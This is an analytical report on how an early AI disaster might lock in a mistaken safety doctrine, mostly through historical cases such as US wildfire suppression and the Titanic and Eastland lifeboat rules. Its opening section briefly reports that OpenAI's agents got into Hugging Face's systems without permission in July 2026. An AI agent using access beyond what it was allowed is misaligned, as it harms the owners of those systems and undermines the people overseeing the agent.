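# How an early AI disaster could lock in a mistaken safety doctrine

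## The claim and how to test it

When a ship sinks or a medicine poisons people, the public often demands an answer, and the government passes a law to prevent a repeat. Many of these laws work. But sometimes people settle on a cause while the shock is fresh, and an institution bases a rule on that cause and keeps enforcing it long after researchers have found that it does more harm than good. The usual example is American wildfire policy. PBS SoCal's *How Forest Burning Could Have Become Federal Policy* recounts how fires that killed at least 85 people in 1910 led the Forest Service to pursue total fire suppression for generations.

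The first serious AI accidents might leave behind a mistake of that kind. The question is current in late 2026 because of an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on a computer largely by themselves) got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without permission. By September, lawmakers were demanding information from OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that at a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September, the chairman, Josh Hawley, asked why American law should not simply make developers pay for the damage their systems cause.

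### Event, lesson, institution, persistence

A disaster leaves a lasting mistake behind only if four things happen in order. Enough people notice the event, they draw the wrong lesson from it, an institution writes that lesson into its rules, and the institution keeps the rule after good evidence against it has turned up. The process can stop at any step, which is sometimes good and sometimes not.

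Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful, widely seen event that puts a problem on the political agenda. Many dangerous episodes never become focusing events. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that organisations which appear to learn from obvious failures find it harder to learn from near misses, where only chance averted the harm, so the risk after a near miss is that people learn nothing.

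Drawing the right lesson from a disaster is difficult even for careful people, because one disaster is a very small sample. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, a review of how organisations learn from experience, report that people tend to overestimate the probability of events that actually happened, pay little attention to sample size, and assume that big effects must have big causes. One result is what the review calls superstitious learning, in which people feel strongly that they have learned something but are wrong about how action and outcome are connected. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, add that organisations have to balance agreeing on an interpretation of a rare event against interpreting it correctly. After a disaster, with the public waiting, agreement is probably more urgent.

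The lessons people draw from a disaster are sometimes ones they already believed. *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events* finds that the content and strength of people's prior beliefs shape their reaction to such events more than anything else does. *Assessing Regulations in the Wake of Disaster*, in The Regulatory Review, summarises an argument by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the policy scholar Christopher Carrigan about how this happens in legislatures. After a disaster, lawmakers blame regulation first, act on incomplete facts, and use the moment to revive pet projects that had lacked public support.

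The lesson people draw from a disaster can be right. In the autumn of 1937, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 71 adults and 34 children in the United States. *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, in The Scientist, explains that a company then needed no government approval to put a new drug on the market. The law changed the next year, closing a real gap.

A lesson then has to get into an institution, and often it doesn't. In *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) suggest that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy produced no significant regulatory change. A lesson that does get in can last a long time. Levitt and March use the word "routines" for everything from formal rules and technologies to the beliefs that support them, and argue that routines outlast the people who wrote them. Training and imitation pass on "the lessons, but not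 the history". A recruit who learns the rule without the circumstances behind it can't easily tell when those circumstances have changed.

Several things can then keep a bad rule in place. The first is what Levitt and March call a competency trap, in which an organisation gets good results from an inferior procedure, gets better at it with use, and never gains enough experience with the superior one to make switching worthwhile. Learning quickly which procedure to favour raises this risk, which is a problem for anyone who wants fast action after a disaster. Second, supporters of a policy read its failures as a sign that nobody has pursued it vigorously enough. Third, switching can be expensive. The economist Paul David's conditions for this sort of persistence, which *Path Dependence* illustrates with railway gauges, include interdependent parts of a system and investments that are hard to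 reverse. However, Levitt and March add that the status quo is unlikely to hold if a new routine is much better than the existing one, so a moderately bad rule may be less likely to be revised than a terrible one.

### What counts as a mistake, and as lock-in

In this report, a safety doctrine is a general rule about how to prevent harm that an institution writes into its laws, budgets, training and habits. A doctrine is mistaken if later evidence shows that it does more harm than an alternative that was available when the institution adopted it. A doctrine is locked in if it persists after good evidence against it exists, because it has become hard to change or because the institution does not gather that evidence, which may be in a journal or another country's records.

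These definitions matter because economists have argued for decades about whether lock-in is real. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, use the contest between the VHS and Beta video formats to separate three claims that are often confused. If the two formats were equally good and VHS won by luck, the outcome depended on history but did no harm. If Beta turned out to be better in ways that no buyer could have known at the time, buyers may regret the outcome, but they made no avoidable error. The outcome was a correctable error only if people knew, or could have known, that Beta was better and had a feasible way of getting it. They call these first-, second- and third-degree path dependence. They accept that the first two are everywhere but think the third is very hard to establish.

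Their distinction sets a demanding standard for claiming that a safety rule is locked in. An agency that adopts a rule in good faith on thin evidence has made, at worst, a regrettable choice. The claim of lock-in becomes serious once the evidence has arrived and there is a workable way to change course. Even then, if rebuilding a system around a better rule would cost more than the better rule is worth, it is sensible to keep the old one, even if adopting it was regrettable.

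Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for claims of inferior lock-in in private markets, but conceded that "in nonmarket contexts less is known". Most safety doctrines are set outside markets. Part of the economists' case is that losses prompt people to look for a better arrangement, and in a market they can profit from finding one. A fire service or a drug regulator usually has no competitor that could take its customers. The economists' scepticism therefore applies only partly to safety doctrines, but it is a good reason to ask for documents and numbers before believing any particular story of lock-in.

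### Too strict, too lax, or aimed at the wrong cause

People who want AI to develop quickly worry about overreaction. Just Security's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* argues that public backlash after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl derailed nuclear power, and that a single large AI disaster could do something similar. The harm from an overly strict doctrine is hard to see, because no one holds an inquiry into a power station that was never built. Measuring that harm requires estimating what would otherwise have happened, and such estimates are easy to dispute.

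Laxity is easier to see, and people may see it too readily after a disaster. *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret* (Bennear, 2017) uses "policy regret" for the feeling after a crisis that officials should have known about the danger and done more. Official inquiries have often reached the same conclusion. The one after Hurricane Katrina found that engineers had designed the levees for "standard" hurricanes rather than the most severe storms, and the inquiries into the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the 2008 financial crisis also found regulation too weak. But an inquiry that starts from a disaster is likely to find that someone should have done more, and the disaster alone doesn't prove that the rule was too lax. Carrigan and Coglianese argue, in The Regulatory Review's summary, that only a ban removes risk entirely and that a disaster can occur even when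 the regulations are functioning perfectly.

A rule can also target the wrong cause, and making it stricter or looser won't fix that. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?*, a companion to a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, imagines a terrorist who uses AI to make a devastating bioweapon. The AI companies respond that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and ask for permission to rush ahead with a more powerful system for pandemic defence. Governments might then tightly control who may use AI but do nothing about the danger the book describes, which is the more powerful system itself.

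### Four tests for a historical case

A historical case supports the claim only if it passes four tests:

1. The doctrine can be traced to the disaster.
2. Later evidence shows that it did net harm, compared with an alternative the institution could have adopted.
3. The institution kept the doctrine after that evidence existed.
4. Other causes, such as money, ideology or an agency's wish to grow, do not explain the doctrine and its survival better.

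The method for the first and last of these comes from political science. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) explains how to search a single case for evidence that can distinguish between competing explanations. Some evidence provides a "hoop" test, which an explanation must pass to remain viable. If an agency already enforced the same rule just as vigorously before the disaster, the disaster did not create the rule. If the rule came afterwards, the disaster may have caused it, but many other explanations also remain possible. Other evidence is a "smoking gun", which strongly supports an explanation if found but weakens it only somewhat if missing. An example would be a memorandum in which the official who wrote the rule gives the disaster as the reason. Collier warns against applying these categories rigidly, since the same document can be strong or weak evidence depending on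 what the researcher already knows.

Rival explanations are harder to separate than the fourth test suggests. In a 2019 addendum, Collier endorses later work showing that they need not exclude one another. For example, a disaster may create a doctrine and a budget may sustain it. In such a case, asking whether the doctrine would have lasted as long without the disaster is more useful than choosing one explanation.

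One of Collier's own examples shows why the second test matters. Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist, argued that horror at the bombings of 1945 created a "nuclear taboo" that influenced later American decisions not to use nuclear weapons. To make that case, she had to establish that the horrified reaction occurred, how widespread it was, and that it amounted to a taboo. If she is right on all of this, the taboo is a lasting norm that people can trace to a terrible event. But many old rules have lasted because they are good, so the taboo is an example of lock-in only if someone can also show that it did more harm than an alternative.

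### Why the famous cases cannot say how common lock-in is

A case that passes all four tests shows that lock-in can happen, but it gives little evidence of how often it does, because people remember these cases for having gone wrong. People rarely discuss a rule that an agency adopted after an accident, found flawed and replaced a few years later.

Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, shows how badly this kind of selection can mislead. Many scholars who studied fast-growing economies such as Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore saw that their governments tightly controlled labour unions, and concluded that controlling labour helps growth. Geddes objected that they also needed to check whether slow-growing countries controlled labour. She scored countries from 1 (free unions) to 4 (severe repression) and compared the scores with economic growth between 1960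 and 1982. Among East Asian countries, repression accounted statistically for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. In a much wider sample of developing countries, it accounted for only 7 per cent, and greater repression was associated with slightly slower growth.

Researchers chose the East Asian sample by region rather than by growth, but the region happened to grow fast. Picking famous disasters probably has the same unintended effect of selecting for the outcome, since a disaster is famous partly for the law that followed it. *Insights and Pitfalls* adds that selection bias should concern researchers who study cases in depth even if they have no interest in generalising.

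Much of the literature on disasters and regulation starts from this skewed sample. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) reports that scholars commonly say new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals, with examples ranging from Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* to the gas leak at Bhopal. Balleisen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose cases in which regulatory change typically did follow, because they wanted to know how it happens, not whether it does. They also note that some important rules, such as the American acid rain programme of 1990, did not follow a crisis. To estimate how common lock-in is, researchers would have to start from a list of disasters compiled without regard to what followed, then count the rules that resulted, the mistaken rules, and the mistaken rules that stayed.

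### What other evidence can add

With so few events to study, researchers have to examine each one more closely or simulate experience, two strategies that March and colleagues describe. They can do the first with detailed case histories and the second with formal models. A model can show that a mechanism is enough to trap even a sensible learner in a false belief under certain assumptions, but not that a real agency meets those assumptions. Experiments can isolate how individual people respond to a failure or a narrow escape, but laboratory volunteers don't have to defend a budget or answer to a minister. Statistical studies come closest to showing how often disasters lock in mistaken doctrines, provided they include the disasters that changed nothing, but judging whether laws were wise is much harder than counting them.

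The incidents of 2026 are the only evidence here that concerns AI directly. They can show what lessons people drew and how quickly, but it is too early for them to show whether a rule proposed this autumn will stay in force after evidence contradicts it.

A few terms come up often in that record. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and many agents run on one. Containment means the technical barriers that keep an AI system under test from reaching outside systems. A guardrail is a limit that developers train into a model or build around it so that it refuses certain requests or cannot take certain actions. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run it on their own machines. The developer cannot recall those copies if it changes its mind.

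People in the AI debate also use "warning shot" to mean an incident short of catastrophe that could prompt action against larger risks. Some use the phrase for events that kill many people. *Warning shots*, a 2026 forum post, reports that many people take for granted that governments will do nothing about large-scale AI risk until such a disaster happens, and that some hope for one. The post describes this hope as grim and the disaster as unnecessary.

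## Wildfire suppression in the United States, 1910 to 2026

In August 1910 the U.S. Forest Service, the agency that runs the national forests, was five years old and, according to the National Forest Foundation, still struggling to establish its purpose. Hundreds of small fires were burning in the drought-stricken northern Rocky Mountains of Idaho and Montana, and the Service had thousands of civilian firefighters and 4,000 soldiers in the field. On 20 August, hurricane-force winds merged the small fires into one. In two days it burned more than 3 million acres, destroyed small towns and killed more than 85 people. One ranger, Edward Pulaski, became a legend for leading his crew into an old mine tunnel and holding them there while the fire passed.

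People could draw two lessons from this. One was that the Service needed more men, trails and lookouts, so that crews could catch every fire while it was small. The other was that no crew can stop a fire in a drought with enough wind, since the Service had just tried with thousands of men and failed. The Service's leaders chose the first. They had some reason to, because crews can put out small fires. But their choice also fits Levitt and March's observation that supporters of a policy read its failure as a sign that nobody pursued it hard enough.

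### What the fires added to an existing policy

Federal fire suppression began before 1910. *A Test of Adversity and Strength*, Rothman's history of fire in the national parks, dates federal fire protection to 1886, when the U.S. Army took over Yellowstone and began fighting its fires. In 1908 Congress let the Forest Service overspend its budget in a fire emergency and ask for the money afterwards. This made firefighting easier to pay for than almost anything else a forester did.

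The 1910 fires brought the Forest Service more money, public support and a shared memory. Henry Graves, who had become chief early that year, made protection from fire the first duty of American forestry. William Greeley, who was in charge of the northern Rockies during the fires, became chief in 1920, and Ferdinand Silcox, his deputy there, became chief in 1933. The fire historian Stephen Pyne, quoted by the National Forest Foundation, writes that the trauma didn't begin to heal for more than thirty years, "until its founding generation had passed from the scene". Levitt and March worried about recruits who learn a rule without the history behind it. For a while the Forest Service had the opposite problem, because its leaders remembered the history well but most of what they remembered was one event.

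Congress passed the Weeks Act in March 1911. Its supporters had campaigned for years, largely over floods and logging in the East, and the 1910 fires helped it pass. The act let the federal government buy forest land around the headwaters of navigable rivers. It also offered to share the cost of fire protection, but only with states that had their own systems for it. This gave states a reason to organise to put fires out, which spread the doctrine well beyond the national forests.

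### The rejection of light burning

An alternative to suppression was already in use. Indigenous peoples had long set fires to improve wildlife habitat, manage crops and clear travel routes. In northern California, some ranchers and timber owners similarly set low fires in cool weather to clear brush and needles from under the big pines, so that a summer fire would have little fuel. They called this light burning. Foresters who opposed it derided it as "Paiute forestry", after a Native people of the region.

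The Forest Service studied light burning after 1910, and its researchers found that the fires scarred trunks and killed seedlings. In 1923 a California committee that included foresters and timber interests rejected the practice, which largely ended the argument in the West for a generation.

The measurements were probably accurate, but the Service wanted its forests fully stocked with timber, so its researchers counted a dead seedling as a lost tree. Many of the surviving seedlings later grew into thickets that can carry flames from the ground into the treetops. A trial that lasts a few seasons can measure the damage from a light fire, but it misses most of the benefit. To learn about the thickets in advance, researchers would have had to burn some tracts regularly, protect others, and compare them decades later.

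Some critics think evidence had little to do with the suppression doctrine. CEPR's *The Deadly Cost of Misguided Federal Wildfire Policy* (2026), an opinion article from a Washington think tank, argues that suppression in the West began as a way to silence Indigenous cultures, under European colonisers and then the Mexican and American governments, and that the economic justification came later. If that is right, the doctrine's roots go back well before 1910. Whatever their motive, laws against burning stopped the people with the longest experience of it from continuing, so foresters had fewer places to see how it worked.

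### The 10 a.m. rule

Silcox made the doctrine absolute in 1935 with the 10 a.m. rule. Crews had to control every fire by 10 a.m. on the day after someone spotted it. If they failed, they had to aim for 10 a.m. the next day. The rule applied in remote mountains as well as near towns.

The policy rested on a run of bad fire seasons and an argument about cost. Small fires cost far less to put out than large ones, so an agency that catches every fire early should save money overall. The New Deal had also given the Forest Service a large supply of cheap labour through the Civilian Conservation Corps, a work programme for unemployed young men. But the argument about cost is weak because it treats each fire as a separate event and leaves out the vegetation that a fire would have burned away, which is still there when the next fire comes.

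At least one experienced forester objected. Elers Koch, who supervised the Lolo National Forest in 1910, argued in 1935 that fighting fires in the most remote parts of the northern Rockies cost a great deal and achieved little. He did not persuade the Service. By 1940, Koch himself doubted that enough fires would ever again escape control at once to repeat 1910, as he wrote in a recollection that the National Forest Foundation reprints.

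For some decades he looked right. Crews put out fires like the ones that had smouldered before the great blaze, which protected people, towns and timber. But the weather also helped. Mountain Journal describes a moist period in the middle of the century that began drying out towards its end. Anyone judging the rule by its results in 1955 would have had trouble separating the effect of the crews' work from that of the rain.

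The South was a partial exception. Many landowners there had never stopped burning their pine woods, and in 1943 the Forest Service began to permit planned burning in southern pine forests. Foresters in the South could therefore compare burned land with unburned land. Foresters in the West could not, because the suppression rule covered every fire. More generally, avoiding an option also prevents people from learning about it. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) report in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* that researchers still have virtually no landscapes entirely free of suppression to use as a control. Even in remote wilderness, crews put out some fires. Data on firefighting effort mostly cover larger fires and include little about the many that crews extinguish quickly.

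### The slow reversal

When Congress created the National Park Service in 1916, the new agency copied the Forest Service's approach to fire. Rothman attributes this mainly to money. Congress gave the parks very little for fires, and the Forest Service controlled the vast majority of federal fire funding, so its approach dominated.

Yet the parks changed first. Their purpose was to preserve landscapes, which gave their managers more freedom to experiment than foresters had. In 1963 the Leopold Report, a review of how the parks should manage nature, called for parks that looked like "vignettes of primitive America", and such a landscape includes fire. The Wilderness Act of 1964 forced every federal land agency to reconsider its plans. In 1968 the Park Service adopted a policy of letting some natural fires burn and setting other fires on purpose, except near homes and essential buildings. It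 then took another ten years to write detailed rules.

The Forest Service followed, letting some lightning fires burn in wilderness areas beginning in the early 1970s and dropping the 10 a.m. rule in 1978. In the early 1990s its chief, Jack Ward Thomas, said openly that crews should fight some fires and let others burn.

Several disasters then tested the new policy. In 1988, fires in and around Yellowstone burned 1.4 million acres and turned fire management into a national political question. In 1994, the South Canyon fire in Colorado killed 14 firefighters. In 2000, park managers lost control of two fires they had set deliberately. One was on the North Rim of the Grand Canyon, and the other forced evacuations at Los Alamos, New Mexico, home of a nuclear weapons laboratory. None of these disasters brought back the old rule. After Yellowstone, the Park Service added safeguards, and that effort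 led to a national fire plan in 1995. By 1988 the policy had twenty years of practice and a formal planning system behind it, which light burning had lacked in 1910, and this probably helped it survive.

Practice changed much less than policy. In a dissertation on how fire managers make decisions, Fillmore (2023) finds that American policy has allowed managers to use wildfires to benefit the land for more than 50 years, but that they do so on a far smaller scale than they fight fires. Many are reluctant to take the risk, and the policy gives them wide latitude without making clear when they should use it. Managers who let a fire burn will have to explain why to investigators if it destroys a town. But if they put out a harmless fire and the unburned brush feeds a disaster thirty years later, probably no one will connect the two.

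### Two ways that suppression can make fires worse

Researchers call the older and better-known mechanism the suppression paradox. Dead wood, brush and young trees build up over years or decades where fire doesn't burn them, and the next fire there is hotter and harder to stop.

The other mechanism is suppression bias, which works immediately. Crews can easily put out a mild fire on a damp day but can do almost nothing about a severe one in a strong wind. If they attack every fire, the ones that escape are mostly severe. Suppose 100 fires start, 90 mild and 10 severe, and crews put out 95 per cent of the mild ones and 20 per cent of the severe ones. About 4 or 5 mild fires and 8 severe fires remain. The share of fires that are severe has risen from 10 per cent to about 64 per cent, even though no fuel has built up and there are slightly fewer severe fires.

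As the example shows, suppression bias makes the typical surviving fire more severe without necessarily increasing the total damage. The net harm depends on what the mild fires would have done. Putting them out does harm if they would have cleared fuel and kept the forest varied, but it is a good idea if they would have burned down houses.

Kreider and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how large the bias could be. They gave each fire its own weather and a random starting day in a 150-day season, then ran it under five approaches to firefighting. In three of these, crews suppressed mild burning more heavily than intense burning and reached the fire after one hour ("maximum" suppression), two hours or four hours. In the fourth, called "progressive", crews made no early attack and later fought intense burning harder than mild burning. In the fifth, nobody fought the fire. The team ran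 1,000 ignitions at each of 25 levels of dryness under all five approaches and repeated this 40 times, which made 5 million simulated fires. They then did the same for 25 levels of fuel.

Under maximum suppression, the proportion of each fire that burned at high severity was on average more than twice as large as with no suppression. Mean severity rose by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 3. A drying climate alone would have needed 102 years to produce the same increase in the model. The area burned also grew faster as conditions worsened:

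| Approach to firefighting | Years for burned area to double as the climate dries | Years for burned area to double as fuel builds up |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum suppression | 14 | 19 |
| No suppression | 39 | 94 |
| Progressive suppression | 44 | 133 |

These are rates of growth from different starting points. Maximum suppression still kept the total area burned lower than no firefighting did. The largest 1 per cent of fires accounted for 91 per cent of the area burned under maximum suppression, compared with 4 per cent when nobody fought the fires. In long-term American records the figure is 98 per cent, so the model roughly reproduces at least this feature of real fires.

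Every fire in the simulation burns on the same slope through uniform fuel, with one wind direction and no natural breaks. No fire affects the fuel available to a later one, so the model leaves out the suppression paradox. Kreider and colleagues think this makes their estimate conservative. They also used a high-emissions climate scenario. With slower warming, climate change would take more than 102 years to match the effect of suppression. The model's most important limit is that it leaves out deaths, homes and timber, so we can't use it to judge whether suppression did more harm than good.

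Some evidence comes from real landscapes. Protected areas, where crews usually suppress fires less, tend to have less severe fires with more varied effects. The Washington Post's *Why setting forest fires on purpose prevents extreme blazes* (2026) reports on a June 2026 study that found that intentional fires, and low-severity fires that managers let burn, significantly lower the chance of a later extreme fire in the same place.

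By contrast, *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* (Brotons, Aquilué and colleagues, 2013) provides good evidence that suppression works for a while. The study calibrated a model of Catalonia, Spain, on a period of weak firefighting and compared its results with eleven later years in which brigades had become much better. In at least two of three sub-regions, the model could not reproduce the actual fires unless it included suppression. In simulations of the near future, strong suppression could offset the effects of climate change. However, the study can't show what happens over a century. The simulations cover only a few decades, and the model takes each year's potential burned area from a distribution that depends mainly on the weather, so vegetation that crews keep from burning in one decade has little chance to cause larger fires in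 the next.

The fuel argument also depends heavily on the type of vegetation. It is strongest in dry pine forests, where light fires used to pass through every few years or decades. In high, cool forests of lodgepole pine, spruce and fir, including much of Yellowstone, natural fires often came a century or more apart and killed most of the trees, so a few decades of suppression change the fuel much less. The argument is also weak in the chaparral of southern California, a dense shrubland that naturally burns fiercely and where people now start fires more often than lightning did. A national rule, whether to put out every fire or to let more of them burn, is therefore a mistake in some of these places.

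### The return to full suppression

In 2026 the federal government went back to fighting every fire. In January Interior Secretary Doug Burgum created the U.S. Wildland Fire Service, which combined the firefighters of four agencies in his department, including the Park Service. *Burgum's wildfire mandate* (Richards, 2026) reports that on 8 April Burgum told senior officials to begin the season with "the presumption of a full suppression strategy" for every wildfire on the department's land. The U.S. Forest Service's *Chiefs fire letter of intent 2026* (2026) sets the same strategy for every unplanned fire in the national forests, which belong to a different department. The National Interagency Fire Center's *Interagency Standards for Fire and Fire Aviation Operations*, the policy manual for federal crews, already lists Burgum's April direction among the documents it implements.

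Officials mostly defend the policy by citing the severity of the fire season. The Colorado Sun (2026) reports that the summer was abnormally hot and dry, that the country had been at its highest level of firefighting commitment since 18 July, and that some requests for crews and equipment went unanswered. Burgum had argued in April that small fires could grow explosively if crews let them take hold. *Trump's fire chief defends crackdown on letting wildfires burn* (Richards, 2026) reports that in August the Wildland Fire Service's chief, Brian Fennessy, challenged his critics to say where in the West they wanted to put fire on the ground. He also argued that firefighters, rather than the agencies that manage the land, should decide when a fire may burn.

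That argument is serious in a summer like 2026, because a fire that managers leave alone in July can occupy crews for weeks if the wind changes. But a shortage of crews is also a reason not to send them after every remote fire. In late June, three federal firefighters died in Colorado while attacking a fire near the Utah border. *Trump administration seeks to stomp out all fires quickly* (Bellisle and Brown, 2026) quotes Timothy Ingalsbee, a former federal firefighter, who asked why the crew was attacking that fire at all. Officials had not yet explained what the crew was trying to protect, so the deaths alone don't prove that the policy was at fault.

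The officials say they aren't bringing back the 10 a.m. rule. Tom Schultz, the chief of the Forest Service, said the agency had made no commitment to that deadline (The Nevada Independent, 2026). Crews may attack a fire directly or use the terrain to contain it. Both departments also accept that forests contain too much fuel. Schultz (2026) told Congress in July that the Forest Service was expanding thinning and prescribed fire, which managers set on purpose under chosen conditions.

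The Agriculture Department has also told the Forest Service to work on removing barriers to prescribed fire (USDA, 2026). The official position is therefore to put out unplanned fires and replace them with prescribed ones. This could work if managers burn and thin enough land to make up for the fires that crews put out, but otherwise fuel will keep building up.

Critics doubt that trying harder to put fires out will help much. Bellisle and Brown report that the four Interior agencies were already extinguishing 98 per cent of the fires they handled, and that some of the most destructive recent fires escaped despite every effort to stop them. David Calkin, a former Forest Service researcher, told them that the more fire people put out, the more fuel accumulates and the harder the next fire is to put out. Steve Ellis, a retired deputy director of the Bureau of Land Management, objected to separating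 firefighters from the people who manage the land.

### Whether a disaster prompted the return

The obvious candidate is the Dragon Bravo Fire, which lightning started on the North Rim of the Grand Canyon on 4 July 2025. The Department of the Interior's *2025 Dragon Bravo Fire* (2026), an official review, reports that the park superintendent chose to "confine and contain" the fire, which means keeping it inside a set area. Between 11 and 13 July it destroyed the historic Grand Canyon Lodge and many other buildings. It eventually burned about 145,500 acres and cost about $141 million to fight. That August, Pyne told a reporter he hoped nobody would use one very bad fire to destroy a good policy, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *How a 'good fire' in the Grand Canyon exploded*.

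Dragon Bravo cannot have been the origin of the whole programme, because parts of it came before the fire. On 20 May 2025, Burgum and the agriculture secretary signed a memo about fighting fires quickly (Department of the Interior, *Secretary Burgum and Secretary Rollins Sign Joint Fire Memo*, 2025). President Trump ordered the consolidation of federal firefighting in June. Senator Tim Sheehy, who founded an aerial firefighting company, also supported consolidation, and had lobbied for a similar state service in Montana before his election in 2024.

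The Los Angeles fires of January 2025 came early enough that they could have influenced these policy changes, and Trump's June order opened by citing them. They are a plausible reason for the reorganisation but a poor one for full suppression, because crews had fought them from the start, in shrubland and city streets, and no one had let them burn to benefit a forest.

The Dragon Bravo fire is a more likely cause of the strict rule of April 2026. Two months after the May memo, a park superintendent could still choose less than full suppression, but by the next season superintendents no longer had that choice. According to *Burgum Faults Park Service in Grand Canyon Fire, Backs Suppression-First Policy*, a Particle.news summary of news coverage, Burgum told Congress that the Park Service's early containment choices had contributed to the losses, and he used the fire to justify both the new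 agency and the directive. The fire probably strengthened a policy that officials already favoured, much as Carrigan and Coglianese say lawmakers use disasters to revive old projects.

The official review found that managers reaffirmed their strategy twice without documenting any reassessment, did not fully include the lodge area in their plans, and did not order enough help in time. The review team blamed leadership and preparation more than drought or extreme fire behaviour. These findings are reasons to manage such fires better, but they don't show that every fire needs full suppression. The review became public only in November 2026, seven months after the directive. Two members of the review team have since objected to unattributed changes in the text, though they agree with its recommendations, according to Firehouse's *Report Changes Criticized by Two on Team Probing Grand Canyon Wildfire*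 (2026).

### How the case fares on the four tests

The suppression doctrine can be traced only partly to the 1910 fires, so it only partly passes the first test. The Army was already fighting fires in Yellowstone in 1886, and suppression is now the main response to wildfire in many parts of the world that had no disaster like the 1910 fires. Without those fires, the United States would probably still have adopted some form of suppression. Their influence is clearer in how absolute the doctrine became, since Silcox, who later wrote the strictest version of the rule, had helped to fight them.

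The evidence that suppression did more harm than good is fairly strong for dry pine forests, where light burning was an available alternative, but weak for chaparral and high mountain forests. Nobody seems to have compared the lives, homes and timber saved over a century with the losses from fires that suppression made worse. Such an assessment would also have to separate the effects of suppression from those of climate change, which is difficult without land where fires were not suppressed to compare against.

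The case passes the third test most clearly, although the formal rule did not last as long as its reputation suggests. If good evidence from western forests had arrived by the early 1960s, the Park Service took only a few years to change its policy and the Forest Service took about fifteen. But putting out nearly every fire was still the dominant practice half a century after the policy changed.

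Rival explanations account for much of that persistence. Early on, foresters saw young trees as a future timber crop, though some timber owners were among the strongest supporters of light burning. Emergency money made it easy to pay for firefighting, while planned burning had to compete for ordinary budgets. Companies that supply aircraft now profit from a more aggressive approach. Above all, people have built homes in and near the forests, so a fire that managers could once have let burn may now threaten a town. Those homes make full suppression more sensible in some places than it was in 1935, but they also make the doctrine harder to abandon where it does harm.

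## Rules made after the Titanic, thalidomide and the 11 September attacks

The histories of lifeboat rules, drug approval and locked cockpit doors are easier to follow than that of wildfire suppression. Governments adopted or tightened all three after a disaster, and critics have since blamed each for deaths, but none had quite the same outcome as the 10 a.m. rule.

### Lifeboats for all, and the Eastland

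When the Titanic sank in April 1912, its 20 lifeboats had room for 1,178 of the 2,223 people on board, according to *Lifeboats of the Titanic*. Many people sensibly concluded that every ship should carry enough boats for everyone. But more boats alone might not have saved everyone, because many of the boats left only half full and two floated off the sinking ship before the crew could launch them properly. The British inquiry's *Report on the Loss of the Steamship "Titanic"* made recommendations about boats, drills and watertight subdivision, the internal walls that keep a damaged ship afloat.

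In April 1912, the US Steamboat Inspection Service, which licensed passenger ships, began to base its lifeboat requirement on the number of passengers instead of the ship's tonnage (Christensen, *Remembering the Eastland*, 2015). An owner with too few boats now had to add more or carry fewer passengers. In January 1914, an international conference in London agreed to require lifeboats for everyone on board. Congress adapted the conference's rules for American ships in the Seamen's Act (*An Act To promote the welfare of American seamen*, 1915), which became law on 4 March 1915. Much of the act deals with sailors' wages, hours and punishments, so Congress passed the lifeboat rules together with a labour reform.

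In December 1913 A. A. Schantz, the vice president of a Great Lakes steamship company, warned a Senate committee that the bill would make ships top-heavy and would probably cause one to capsize. One capsized nineteen months later. But Schantz had a commercial reason to oppose the bill, so senators could easily have dismissed his warning as self-interested.

The ship that capsized was the Eastland, an excursion steamer with a history of instability. Its builders had never made a passenger ship. After the designer had calculated its metacentric height, a measure of how strongly a ship rights itself when it leans, the yard apparently shortened the hull by 60 feet and added a passenger deck. Nobody tested the result. The crew steadied the ship by pumping water into ballast tanks, but the tanks had no gauges, so the engineers estimated the level from how long the pumps had been running. In July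 1904 the ship leaned so far to both sides that it nearly capsized, and similar episodes followed. Its owners at the time took out half-page newspaper advertisements offering a reward to anyone who could prove it unseaworthy.

In the spring of 1915 workers laid between 30 and 60 tons of concrete over the Eastland's rotting decks. In early July the owners added three lifeboats and six rafts, weighing 10 to 14 tons, to the top deck. The Seamen's Act would not take effect until November, but the owners feared it would reduce the number of passengers the ship could carry. The extra boats also let them raise that number immediately to 2,500, compared with 2,000 in 1913. Even then, by Christensen's figures, the boats and rafts could hold only 776 people.

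On the morning of 24 July 1915, 2,500 people boarded the Eastland at a dock on the Chicago River for the Western Electric company's annual picnic. The ship leaned away from the dock, came upright, leaned again and rolled onto its side. Christensen counts 841 passengers and three crew among the dead, while the court that later heard the case counted 835 passengers. Both passenger figures are higher than the Titanic's, which Lochbaum puts at 829 in *What is the "Eastland Phenomena"?*.

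Lochbaum argues that the Eastland very probably would not have capsized if the Titanic had not sunk. Hilton's *Eastland* (1995), the first comprehensive account of the disaster, also gives the new boats and rafts an important role, but alongside older faults. According to a summary by its publisher, Stanford University Press, the ship was stable when new, but alterations in its first season left it only marginally stable. The boats and rafts then made it much more top-heavy, and it capsized 22 days later, the first time it carried its new full load. Hilton rejects the popular explanation that the passengers all rushed to one side.

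The timing supports him. In its early years the Eastland had a licence for 2,800 passengers or more and never quite capsized, which suggests that the weight added later mattered. But the boats were only part of that weight. The concrete weighed at least twice as much, although it lay lower in the ship, where each ton does less harm. The extra passengers probably outweighed the boats too, since 500 people at 140 pounds each weigh 35 tons. The lifeboat rule helped put them aboard by tying the number of passengers to the number of boats. Some experts at the time doubted that the size of the crowd made much difference.

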